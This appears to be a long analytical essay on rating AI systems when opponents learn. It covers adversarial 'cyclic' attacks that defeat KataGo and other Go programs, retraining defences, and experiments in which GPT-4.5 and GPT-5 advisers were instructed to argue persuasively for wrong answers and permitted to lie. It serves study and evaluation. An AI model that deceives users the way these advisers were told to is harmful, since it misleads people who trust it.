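The last row is based on only 50 games, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent. But a move with 10 million visits takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, so few opponents will face KataGo at that setting. The researchers also took five games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and went back to the last position in each where it could still have won. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

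### Pelrine's games

*Game analysis* gives Pelrine's level as 6 dan, which is strong for an amateur but well below the top professionals. *Human games*, another page on the project's website, lists his results, and Wang and colleagues add two of the handicap games:

| Opponent | Visits per move | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo bot on the KGS server | Not given | Won 14 of 15 |
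| JBXKata005 with a head start of 3, 5 or 9 stones | Not given | Won with each head start |
| Leela Zero, another superhuman program | 4,096 | Won 6 of 9 |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 | Won |
| KataGo | 100,000 | Won |

JBXKata005 was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time, and its operator had no connection with the researchers. A top human player given a nine-stone head start would win virtually every game against any opponent. The researchers do not say how many attempts Pelrine needed for the wins at 100,000 visits, so those games show that the attack can work at that setting but not how often it does.

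Pelrine's score of 14 out of 15 puts him about 458 points ahead of JBXKata005, by the formula that converts scores into rating gaps. The exact 95 per cent interval for his score runs from 68 to 99.8 per cent, so the gap could be from about 130 to 1,110 points. He is clearly ahead even at the bottom of that range. The score slightly understates how reliable the attack was, because Pelrine also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

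By ordinary ratings, Pelrine should have lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues convert several players' ranks to the scale of a site that rates professionals, on which the world's best player had 3,845 points. By the same method, a European 6 dan like Pelrine would have about 2,500. If JBXKata005 was only as good as the world's best player, it was about 1,350 points ahead of Pelrine, who should have won one game in 2,400. His actual result was what would be expected of a player rated about 1,800 points higher than he was. KataGo has an estimated 4,500 points with just 512 visits, which would give Pelrine one win in about 100,000 games, and he beat it when it used 100,000 visits. These estimates are rough because they stretch the rating formula across huge gaps, but an error of several hundred points wouldn't change the conclusion.

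Pelrine had not become a world-class player. If a study had tested JBXKata005 against 6-dan amateurs who were each playing it for the first time, the bot would almost certainly have won every game, despite being vulnerable to an exploit that worked nearly every time.

### How hard the attack was to learn

Wang and colleagues say that Pelrine learned the attack by studying the program's game records, but they don't say how many hours this took or how many practice games he played. His 14 wins measure the program's skill against a practised opponent, but because we don't know how much he practised, it is hard to predict how soon another player could do the same.

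Pelrine seems to have learned a general idea rather than a list of moves. The attacking program planned its games around KataGo's replies and did badly against other programs, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine won 6 of 9 against Leela Zero, though Leela Zero was using about a tenth of the search it had used against the attacking program. Other people have since used the attack successfully against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and at least two more programs, FineArt and Sai.

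It is less clear how good at Go a person has to be. Tony Wang, the paper's lead author, is a novice, but the researchers report only his games against the attacking program, not any in which he tried the attack on KataGo. The attacking program plays ordinary Go at about a novice's level, so the attack does not strictly require a strong player. But the program can run KataGo's own network to predict its reply to each move. A human novice would have to guess, while also keeping enough of the board to win after the capture. Most novices would probably fail at first, though nobody has published a test of this.

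### Three players that no single scale can rank

Tony Wang beat the attacking program twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. In a month on KGS, the program played more than 2,300 games against the public and reached a rank of around 17 kyu, roughly that of a novice. The program beats KataGo but loses to novices, whom KataGo would beat every time.

Elo ratings can't represent this cycle, just as they couldn't represent the one between the two AlphaGo versions and Zen, and the error here is far larger. The attacker's 97.3 per cent score puts it about 620 points above KataGo with 4,096 visits. KataGo is thousands of points above a novice, but suppose the gap is only 2,000. The attacker would then be 2,620 points above the novice, who should win less than one game in three million. The novice won both games. Lowering the attacker's rating to fit those games would put it far below KataGo, which it nearly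 always beats.

The attacker's rating therefore depends almost entirely on its opponents. Its games against KataGo would give it a rating above 5,100, more than 1,200 points higher than the best human player's, but its games against the public on KGS gave it a beginner's rating. Some earlier research had argued that cycles like this one should become rarer as players get stronger.

One weakness in the evidence is that the attacker still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves when it played people, which must have made its planning worse. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human players would have helped much, because the attacks often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

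They also point out that people on KGS can play the same bot many times and adjust to it, so a bot's rank there doesn't reflect only first sessions. But JBXKata005 had reached 9 dan, the top official rank, so evidently few of its regular opponents had found the cyclic attack.

### Retraining KataGo against the attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting about 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023 the original attacker almost never won, even against KataGo with very little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new versions, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the May 2023 network with 4,096 visits.

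Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was this retraining by KataGo's developers, tested in the program's December 2023 and May 2024 versions. For the second, the researchers trained an older KataGo network for nine rounds against an attacker that also improved each round. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind was causing the problem. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

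| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a bigger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic | 4,096 | 59% |
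| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

With the amount of search shown in the table, every program plays at or above the level of the best humans, although the vision transformer only barely does. Its losses suggest that the weakness does not come from the type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from how these programs learn, since a program that mostly plays itself may never need to explore unusual positions.

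The defences did work against attacks that the programs had already faced. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from the two attacks on the December 2023 network to its training. Against the May 2024 network, the same cyclic attacker's win rate fell from 65 to 3 per cent with 4,096 visits, and the same gift attacker lost all 200 of its games. A test using only these old attacks would have made the repair look like a great success. But a new attacker, which needed less extra training than either of those two, found another kind of ring and won 75 per cent of its games. A person can answer all of these rings in the same simple way, by capturing the small group inside before the attacker can close in. The retrained networks had learned to handle particular rings without learning that general answer.

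The nine rounds of training made new attacks harder in some respects. Two further attackers won 81 and 91 per cent of games against the final version with 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 per cent with 4,096. This version was about 107 points weaker than the original network in ordinary play, so some of the protection meant a loss of general strength.

### Which of the new attacks a person could copy

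Pelrine studied the records of four of the new attacks and tried to use them himself, again without computer help during the games.

| Attack | Opponent | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | Vision transformer, 65,536 visits | Won; the easiest of the four |
| Cyclic, with a bigger ring | KataGo, December 2023, 4,096 visits | Won on the third attempt |
| Cyclic, the version that won 65% | KataGo, December 2023, 512 visits | Won once, after more than 20 attempts |
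| Gift | KataGo, December 2023, 256 and 512 visits | Failed in several attempts |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Pelrine could make this work when KataGo had no search. With more search, the attack works only if KataGo searches the gift enough to rate it worthwhile, but not enough to find what goes wrong afterwards. The attacking program could balance the whole board precisely enough to bring this about, but Pelrine could not.

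The version of the cyclic attack that took more than 20 attempts required Pelrine to combine several difficult shapes. He won when his last threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, which may have made KataGo less likely to search for the danger. He suspects he had missed subtleties in the program's method.

These results are the best available evidence of how much effort the attacks take. One win in just over 20 games is a score of slightly less than 5 per cent, which corresponds to a deficit of about 500 rating points. That is far better than ordinary ratings predict for an amateur, but far worse than 14 out of 15. If Pelrine had stopped there, the retraining would have looked like a fairly good defence against people, even though programs could still beat it. But the attack with the bigger ring then worked on his third attempt, against the same network with eight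 times as much search. How hard the network is for a person to beat seems to depend heavily on which attack is known, and this can change whenever somebody trains another attacker.

Pelrine also probably had as much experience with these attacks as anyone by 2024, so other players might need many more attempts.

He tested the bigger ring on the December 2023 network but not on the May 2024 one, so his win does not show that a person could beat the newer version. The May 2024 network is the latest that Tseng and colleagues attacked. They did not test the larger, stronger type of network that KataGo's developers began to release that month, so we can't tell from their results how the networks of 2025 and 2026 would do. New cyclic attacks beat every retrained version they tried, so it would be risky to assume without a similar test that later ones are safe.

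### Does the attack make KataGo weaker?

One can accept all these results and still say that KataGo is as strong as its rating. Such rings rarely come up in normal play. KataGo was public for about three years before the attack, apparently without anyone exploiting the weakness, and the discovery did not change how it plays against ordinary opponents. Its users mostly want a practice partner or an analysis of their own games and have no reason to build rings, so the original rating is still accurate for them.

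This argument depends on the opponents staying uninformed, and they have not. The researchers published their code and many of the games, people used the attack against several other programs, and online players found new arrangements of the ring by themselves. A small number of informed opponents can also make a surprisingly large difference to the rating of a very strong program. Suppose that a bot scores 99.9 per cent against ordinary opponents, which puts it 1,200 points ahead of them, and that opponents who know the attack do as well as Pelrine did against JBXKata005:

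| Games against opponents who know the attack | Bot's overall score | Bot's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | 1,085 |
| 1 in 100 | 99.0% | 795 |
| 1 in 10 | 90.6% | 395 |

The bot loses about 400 points when only one game in 100 is against an informed opponent. The loss depends on the share of games rather than the share of people, so one person who plays the bot all day could have a large effect. People are more likely to learn an exploit and use it repeatedly if they gain something from winning.

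The claim that average strength is untouched was therefore a good description of KataGo before publication, but it poorly predicts how any bot with the same weakness will do against the public. The size of the error depends on how many people learn the attack, which nobody has measured. Wang and colleagues worry more about similar failures in systems such as automated trading, where other traders could profit from finding one. They also accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and their experiments cannot show how common such weaknesses are elsewhere.

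## Persuasion with and without feedback: when people learn to discount a wrong adviser

Someone who takes bad advice from a chatbot may never find out, unlike a Go player who loses a ring of stones and knows at once that something went wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people took advice several times from the same adviser, which was always right, right half the time or always wrong. Only some of them learned the correct answers afterwards, so the experiments show how much learning depends on feedback.

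### Thirty questions and five conversations

Each person first answered 30 two-choice questions, half about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. In one, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and people had to say whether the jar was half full on day 5 or day 9 (the answer is day 9). Students in the first experiment got 49 per cent right, about the same as guessing at random. Across the experiments, people who said they were at least 90 per cent confident were wrong 45 per cent of the time.

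Each person then discussed five of these questions by text with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. The adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. It had hidden instructions to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, and it was allowed to lie. The students knew only that they would talk to "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

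On the first four questions, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. It agreed with the student's original answer on two of them and disagreed on the other two. It always disagreed on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues mostly measure success by how often students switched to the adviser's answer when it had disagreed with them.

When a question has only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can pick the other answer. An adviser that guessed would make four errors in a row one time in 16, so four straight errors don't prove that an adviser is always wrong, but they are a good reason to stop trusting it.

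### With feedback, people trusted the wrong adviser less

The first experiment included 123 psychology students, who saw the correct answer after each conversation. The second had 128 students and left out this feedback. The table shows how often the adviser changed people's minds.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Question 1, with feedback | Question 4, with feedback | Last question, with feedback | Last question, no feedback |
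|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% | 89% |

The 24-point gap between the best and worst advisers on question 1 can't come from learning, because nobody had received feedback yet. One adviser argued for true answers and the other for false ones, which may be harder to defend. By question 4 the gap had grown to 60 points.

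The figures for single questions are rough. Only about half of each group faced an adviser that disagreed on each question, so the fall from 56 to 35 per cent is based on about 18 people at each point and has a margin of error of around 30 points. The gap on the last question is better evidence because it includes everyone and Jones and colleagues planned the test in advance.

The always-wrong adviser's success then rose from 35 per cent on question 4 to 61 per cent on the last question. However, the researchers had chosen the first four questions from those each student had answered most confidently (91 per cent confidence on average) and the last from those the student was least sure about (21 per cent), so the rise doesn't show that people had started to trust the adviser again.

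People who are unsure often change their answer anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence as a fraction. This gives about 40 per cent for the last question and about 5 per cent for the earlier ones. The adviser's success rate was therefore about 21 points above this baseline on the last question and about 30 points above it on question 4, so by this rough measure its influence had not recovered. The adviser also argued for the correct answer half the time on the last question, whereas its earlier claims had all been false.

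Still, 61 per cent is well above 40, and students who had fully learned from the first four questions would have ignored the adviser. Yet in a survey afterwards, they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 and estimated fairly accurately how often it had been wrong. People can therefore recognise an adviser's weakness and still fail to act on it, which is another reason not to rely on exit interviews.

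### Without feedback, four errors made no difference

In the second experiment, the difference between the advisers disappeared. On the last question, the adviser that had been wrong four times in a row succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the one with a perfect record. Success rates did not change systematically from one question to the next.

The students were somewhat sensitive to bad arguments. On the first four questions, the always-right adviser changed their minds 83 per cent of the time and the always-wrong one 53 per cent. This gap was present from the first question and did not grow, so Jones and colleagues think it came from the arguments themselves. Students sometimes resisted a false claim when they felt sure of the answer, but they did not become more sceptical of the adviser's next claim.

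The researchers had expected people to learn something without feedback, as people had in two earlier studies. In one of these, advisers estimated the dates of historical events. People can tell that an adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 knows little history. But when a question has only two possible answers, both may look plausible, and a fluent explanation can make the wrong one look better.

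The experiment also made the advice harder to check than usual. The students had to answer without looking anything up, and the researchers excluded the few who admitted they had. Outside the laboratory, a suspicious person could check the sourdough puzzle in a minute, so the result is probably too pessimistic about questions that a quick search can settle.

### Conversations and one-line hints

The first two experiments took place at different times, so their students may have differed in other ways. In the third, Jones and colleagues assigned 420 students at random to receive feedback or not. They gave half the students a one-line hint that named an answer without reasons, instead of a conversation. The adviser was either always right or always wrong on the first four questions.

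This time the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, on average 95 per cent. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

| Type of advice | After four correct answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

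The two conversation rows contain the figures in the paper's abstract, 67 against 21 per cent with feedback and 48 against 38 per cent without. The difference without feedback is small enough to be chance, so it is weak evidence that people preferred the bad adviser.

The abstract presents the first pair as evidence that people learn to trust helpful models more. They did, but trusting the adviser on this question was a mistake, because everyone had started with the right answer. Feedback protected students who had a bad adviser and made those with a good one easier to mislead. The always-right adviser talked 67 per cent of people who had seen proof of its record out of a correct answer, compared with 38 per cent of those who had not. With about 50 people in each group, the difference is roughly three standard errors.

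The always-wrong adviser's 21 per cent was not statistically distinguishable from chance. But chance alone would have changed only about 3 per cent of answers, so the adviser may well have kept some influence even over people who were sure they were right and had just seen it be wrong four times.

An adviser's record also mattered when people saw only hints, so they may have learned mainly whether the source was usually right or wrong, and little about how it argued. On the main measure, the record's effect was not significantly larger for conversations than for hints, though a secondary measure based on confidence suggested a difference.

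Participants could also have learned from the advisers' tactics. Jones and colleagues used another language model to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations from the four experiments. When AI advisers argued for a false answer, they used mathematics less often and were more likely to acknowledge the other person's point before disagreeing. Someone who believed an adviser only when it used mathematics would have judged about 60 per cent of its claims correctly, by a rough calculation from the reported odds. This rule is weak, but a person who had read about it could use it without any feedback.

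The advisers also changed a little during a session. Each could see its earlier conversations with the same person, and the AI advisers abandoned their assigned answer in 0.8 per cent of first conversations but 9 per cent of fifth ones. Some of the fall in success within a session could therefore come from the adviser arguing less well. This is unlikely to explain the effect of feedback, because the groups without feedback talked to the same model under the same instructions.

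### Language models against human advisers

For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online, with an average age of 37. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired, and some people received advice from another participant instead. Everyone got feedback. The adviser was right on either all or half of the first four questions. The 263 people who received advice were not told whether it came from a person or a machine, but 94 per cent of those who had GPT-5 guessed correctly.

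Across all five questions, people ended up with their adviser's answer 83 per cent of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65 per cent when it was human. These figures, the third pair in the abstract, include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the person from the start. But GPT-5 was also far ahead on the first question, when it disagreed with the person and nobody yet knew its record, so its lead did not depend on a good reputation.

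People were about equally confident about the first four questions and the last, which makes it easier to see how their trust changed. The first column uses the groups whose adviser was right half the time, because the adviser's claims in those groups were a mix of true and false, as they were on the last question.

| Adviser | First question | Last question, after a half-right record | Last question, after a perfect record |
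|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 55% | 90% |
| Another participant | 50% | 45% | 51% |

A good record helped GPT-5 but barely helped the human advisers, possibly because many of them could not explain the correct answer even when they had to argue for it. When defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for GPT-5. For example, one said that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

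When GPT-5 and the human advisers were both right half the time, GPT-5's lead fell from 24 points to 10. When both were always right, GPT-5 led by 39 points on the last question. The groups are too small to measure these changes precisely, but the results suggest that how a language model compares with people after some practice depends on how often it has visibly been right.

### Whether a single session overstates or understates persuasion

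Most persuasion studies measure people's first encounter with a system, and Jones and colleagues point out that this could bias the results in either direction. If people learn to recognise bad advice, a single session will overstate how persuasive an unreliable system is in regular use. If they come to trust a system because it is accurate, useful or pleasant to talk to, a single session will understate how easily it could mislead them later.

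The fourth experiment shows signs of both. If each attempt to change someone's mind counts as a game between adviser and listener, GPT-5 began with a lead of about 180 rating points. Its lead fell to about 35 points after it had been right half the time, and rose to about 380 after it had been right every time. A study that stopped at the first question would have given GPT-5 the same rating in both cases.

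The evidence that trust can fall is stronger than the evidence that it can grow. In their planned comparison, Jones and colleagues found no significant rise in trust, from 83 to 90 per cent, but the 83 per cent figure includes an unusually large share of true claims. The fairer comparison, from 74 to 90 per cent, is just statistically significant, and a third version of the analysis found no significant rise. They conclude that trust starts high and is lost rather than gained. Trust that started at 74 or 83 per cent did not have much room to rise.

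A single session could still seriously underestimate how persuasive an adviser can be when it is usually right and then argues for something false. In the first experiment, the adviser with a perfect record persuaded people of a false answer 96 per cent of the time on the last question, though they had been unsure of their own answers. The third experiment is more worrying, because the students were confident and correct, and a good record they could verify made them much easier to mislead. This can happen without deliberate deception. A system that gives good answers about cooking and homework might make an honest mistake about medicine, and a user who had come to rely on it might not check.

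These results come from brief conversations. They lasted 1.2 minutes on average in the first experiment, so a student spent about six minutes with the adviser in total. The students also had no financial incentive to answer correctly. The finding that people fail to learn without feedback comes entirely from psychology students at one American university talking to GPT-4.5, because everyone in the fourth experiment received feedback. Nobody knows whether older adults using a 2026 model would do better, though GPT-5 was already more persistent than GPT-4.5. It never abandoned its assigned answer in 702 conversations, and it made misleading statements more often when it argued for a false one.

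### Why political and personal advice rarely comes with feedback

A lost game is very good feedback because it comes quickly and both players accept the result. The students with feedback had an equally clear signal, since the correct answer appeared on the screen as soon as they chose.

Political persuasion offers almost no feedback of this kind. Suppose a chatbot persuades a voter to support a new housing policy. The government may never adopt it. If it does, rents may take years to change, and interest rates or migration may also affect them. The voter can't see what would have happened without the policy, and people who disagreed about it beforehand will probably disagree about whether it worked. Some of the disagreement may also be about values, in which case no result could show that the chatbot was wrong.

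Advice about careers or relationships does have consequences, but they are hard to learn from for the same reason that Gautam Rao's poker results were hard to interpret. Luck has a large effect, and people make far fewer important decisions than Rao played hands. If a good adviser's career suggestions work out 50 per cent of the time and a bad one's 40 per cent, someone would have to follow about 100 of the bad adviser's suggestions before the difference reached two standard errors. People also tend to ask for advice about things they don't understand, which makes mistakes harder to notice.

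A first-session measurement may therefore be a better guide to repeated use in politics than in Go, because people get little information about politics that could make them more sceptical of an adviser. But this extrapolates from physics puzzles, and Jones and colleagues are unsure whether their results apply to subjects on which people hold strong views tied to their identity. On those subjects, people may resist an adviser from the start, or trust it because it agrees with them.

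### A 15-minute lesson in how language models work

If experience without feedback teaches so little, instruction might work better. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which the learner plays the part of a language model in training. The learner first predicts the next word in a text, then imitates sample answers to questions, and finally chooses between two acceptable answers, earning a reward for picking the preferred one. Some of the tutorial's examples show how a model can use emotional appeals or personal details to persuade.

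The study included 274 American adults. About half took the tutorial, and the others watched a video about the history of AI. Each person then interacted with one of three persuaders, all based on the model GPT-4o. One asked for a charitable donation, another tried to get money without naming a specific cause, and the third was a hotel-booking assistant that promoted certain hotels.

The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the number of people persuaded fell by less than 42 per cent. If half of the untrained people gave in, about 37 per cent of the trained ones would. The estimate is very uncertain. When the analysis allows for differences between the three situations, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction in odds runs from 1 to 66 per cent.

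The LLMimic tutorial taught people about language models in general, so it is closer to general practice than to learning an exploit, such as the weakness Kellin Pelrine studied in one Go program. Its effects were correspondingly broad, as people who took it were less likely to give to the persuader with no cause and also less likely to give to the charity. A system's persuasion score could therefore fall because the public has learned more about AI, even if nobody has practised with that system.

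It is not clear why the tutorial worked. People who took it rated their own AI literacy higher, but neither those ratings nor trust in AI predicted who resisted persuasion. Participants also knew that no real money would change hands, so the effect might be weaker in real life. Fan and colleagues did not retest them later, so the effect might also fade within days.

### Studies that last for weeks

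Five conversations in one sitting can't show what happens to someone who uses the same chatbot for months. Several studies follow people for longer, but most measure how long the effect of one conversation lasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained a month later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A system that talks to people only once therefore has much less lasting influence than its first-session score suggests. But these people were forgetting or reconsidering, and had no chance to learn how the persuader argued.

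Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, did test repeated use. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake and discussed them with an AI built to give accurate answers. The AI's help improved their accuracy by 21 per cent on average. But when they judged new items alone in the fourth week, their accuracy was 15.3 per cent lower than at the start. Each unaided test used only a few new items, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If people become worse at judging claims for themselves, they may become less able to notice when a usually reliable adviser is wrong.

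Daily use can also change whom people want to turn to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. According to the title, their preferences shifted even when they had not chosen AI support. This fits the idea that reliance can grow with use, but the study did not test whether ChatGPT could then persuade them of something false.

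The *Talk2AI* dataset (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to a practised-opponent study. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with the same language model about the same topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation). After every conversation, they rated how much it had changed their opinion and how convinced they still were of their original arguments.

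Carrillo and colleagues describe the data without reporting whether persuasion rose or fell over the four weeks. The records are public and in chronological order, so another researcher could check. Any result would need cautious interpretation, because the 770 participants are only 29 per cent of the people who registered, and those who found the model annoying or unconvincing may have been more likely to drop out. The models also had instructions to point out fallacies rather than to defend wrong answers. Since nobody told the participants which claims were true, the data can't show how quickly people would learn to discount a bad adviser if they found out it was wrong.

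## How to design and read a rating study when opponents learn

Data from several of the studies described so far could probably show whether people were learning, because researchers recorded every game with its date, though they published only one average. Reporting the results in order would have taken little extra work. But a volunteer can't later play thirty more games against a version of the AI that no longer exists, so most of the important choices come before the first game.

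### Choices to make before anyone plays

Every later choice depends on the claim the study has to support. A first-session rating needs many different people, a practised-opponent rating needs fewer people who each play far more, and a claim about the worst case needs a search for exploits. One study can cover more than one of these, but the researchers should say in advance which number will be their main result. Otherwise they may be tempted to pick whichever looks best.

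The next step is to freeze the system and label the frozen version. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) did this in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Generals.io is an online war game in which two players move armies around a grid, see only the area near their own land, and try to capture each other's base. The researchers put one saved version of their agent on the game's public ladder and left it unchanged for two months. It played under two accounts, and the researchers excluded the games that development versions had already played on one of them.

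A label should cover everything that affects play, including the amount of search, the time limit, any hidden instructions and the degree of randomness. Developers may change an online system without notice. Running the same test positions or questions every week would catch some of these changes.

Researchers then have to decide how many sessions to run and how many games to include in each. Students could play 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors in under twelve minutes, while two professional testers needed six hours to learn one Capture the Flag map, so the number of sessions means little without the number of games and hours played. Researchers can run a small pilot in which two or three keen players continue until they stop improving, then make the main study at least that long.

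People also learn from what they can see between games, and a study should state what that was.

| What people get | What it lets them do | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| The result of each round or game | Check whether an idea worked | Students playing rock-paper-scissors |
| Records of their own past play | Find the point where things went wrong | Debaters reviewing their conversations |
| Other people's games and notes | Copy ideas they would never have had | Dota 2 players comparing notes online |
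| An offline copy of the system | Practise as much as they like, unobserved | KataGo users |

The case in the last row is the most awkward for a rating study because the number of official sessions no longer measures how much people have practiced. Asking them to log their private games helps, but doesn't fully solve the problem.

Pay matters too, since an unpaid volunteer has little reason to spend an evening on an idea that will probably fail. Paying for every win from the start discourages experiments, because players give up the payment whenever an experiment loses the game. If researchers pay only for late wins, people may not try in the early games, and the results will then exaggerate how much they learned. One solution is to separate rated games, which always pay the same for a win, from unrated practice games, in which people can test odd ideas without losing money. Researchers should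 still include the unrated games when they count how much each player has practiced.

### An invented study, reported by block

Suppose that people each play 40 games against a frozen program. On average they score 10 per cent in the first five games, 30 per cent in the next ten and 60 per cent in the last 25. The usual conversion from scores to Elo points gives the program's lead in each block:

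| Games | People's score | Program's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 10% | 382 |
| 6 to 15 | 30% | 147 |
| 16 to 40 | 60% | −70 |
| All 40, pooled | 46% | 26 |

The program was far stronger than its opponents at the start and clearly weaker by the end. It was hardly ever slightly stronger, as the pooled lead of 26 points suggests. That figure depends mostly on how long the study ran. If the study had stopped after 15 games, the pooled lead would have been 207 points. If it had continued to 100 games, with people still scoring 60 per cent, the program would have been 31 points behind in the pooled figure.

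The pooled figure is still worth reporting because it is the right summary for anyone who expects opponents with the same mix of experience. It also makes the study easier to compare with older studies that reported only a pooled figure.

A single person's blocks are too short to be much use, since five games at a 10 per cent win rate yield half a win on average. With 40 people, the first block has 200 games, and its 95 per cent interval runs from a lead of about 310 points to one of about 480. The last block has 1,000 games and an interval from −49 to −92. These intervals are too narrow because they treat every game as independent, when some people learn quickly and others never do. It is better to resample whole people, keeping each person's games together and in order. Straka and colleagues similarly resample whole days of ladder games and replay them chronologically, so that a good or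 bad day stays intact.

When weaker players drop out, the results can look as if people learned even when they didn't. Suppose 20 people score 50 per cent throughout and another 20 score 10 per cent, for an overall score of 30 per cent. If the weaker 20 quit halfway, the score in the second half rises to 50 per cent and the program's lead falls from 147 rating points to zero, though nobody has improved. The block table should therefore also show results for only the people who finished, along with how many left and what they were scoring when they did.

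Online ladders usually show a rating that changes after every game, which is a sort of moving average. Its memory depends on K, the constant that sets how far one result moves the rating. Straka and colleagues estimate this memory at about 400/K games, so a rating with K = 10 reflects roughly the last 40 games and one with K = 40 the last ten. A rating with a shorter memory reflects learning sooner but is much noisier. When Straka and colleagues recalculated two months of ladder results, their agent led the next player by about 155 points with either value. The lower bound on that lead was 66 points with K = 10 but −102 with K = 40, so the lead at K = 40 could have been due to chance.

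Small samples are a problem even when nobody learns. If a program's true loss rate is q, the chance that it loses none of 20 games is (1 − q)^20, which is still 5 per cent when q is about 14 per cent. A perfect record over 20 games therefore cannot rule out a loss rate of about one game in seven, which corresponds to a rating lead of only about 317 points. The Generals.io agent won all 13 of its ladder games in those two months against Human.exe, a bot with hand-written rules. The same calculation shows only that its true win rate is probably above 79 per cent. A program needs about 300 games without a loss to bring the upper bound on its loss rate down to 1 per cent. If opponents are improving, even that bound applies only to the period in which they played.

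### Better at the game, or better against this program?

In the invented study, people gained 452 points on the program. They might have found its weaknesses or just learned to play the game.

*RuleSmith* (2026) has a good example of people learning to play. The paper is mainly about adjusting the rules of a small strategy game to give two unequal sides an even chance. In one experiment, three of its authors each played 40 games against two language models from the same family, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Each person played ten games for each combination of model and side, in random order, without knowing which model they faced. Together they won 55 of 60 games against the smaller model and 48 of 60 against the larger one.

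Most of the models' 17 wins came in a participant's first games, before the participant paid attention to the scoring rules. The models won those games on a final count of resources, battles won and surviving units. Knowing the scoring rules helps against any opponent, so the participants' improvement looks like general practice, with no sign that they were exploiting a weakness in the models. *RuleSmith* does not report which games the models won. If 12 of the 17 wins had come in each person's first ten games, the models would have won 40 per cent of those games and under 6 per cent of the rest, but their overall win rate would still be 14 per cent.

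The random order made the comparison between the two models fairer. If everyone had played the smaller model first, the larger one would have met more experienced opponents and looked weaker than it was. Randomising spreads the learning across both models, at least on average. Estimating how either model would do against an experienced player still requires a breakdown by block.

To separate the two kinds of improvement, researchers can introduce an unfamiliar opponent of similar strength late in the study. Call the original program A and the new one B, and suppose that newcomers score 10 per cent against each. After 40 games against A, people play five against B. If they have only learned about A, they should score about 10 per cent against B, whereas if they have only become better players, they should do as well against B as they now do against A.

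| Practised people's score against B | Gain from general practice | Gain specific to A |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 points | 452 points |
| 25% | 191 points | 261 points |
| 60% | 452 points | 0 points |

Each person must play only a few games against B, because people start learning about B as soon as they meet it. With 40 people and five games each, a score of 25 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish the three rows. People should also know that the opponent has changed. Otherwise they may keep using a trick that worked only on A, lose, and seem to have learned less about the game than they have.

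Finding a B of exactly the right strength is hard, but researchers can avoid the problem by running the study in both directions. Half the people practise against A and then play B, and the other half practise against B and then play A. Each program then has its own comparison group of newcomers, so the two programs need only be roughly equal in strength.

Ratings from games between programs are a poor way to choose B, because two programs with similar ratings can be quite different opponents for a person. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained several agents to play competitive Pokémon. Among the agents that always used one particular team, the one with the highest Elo rating lost 83 of 100 games to another rated slightly lower.

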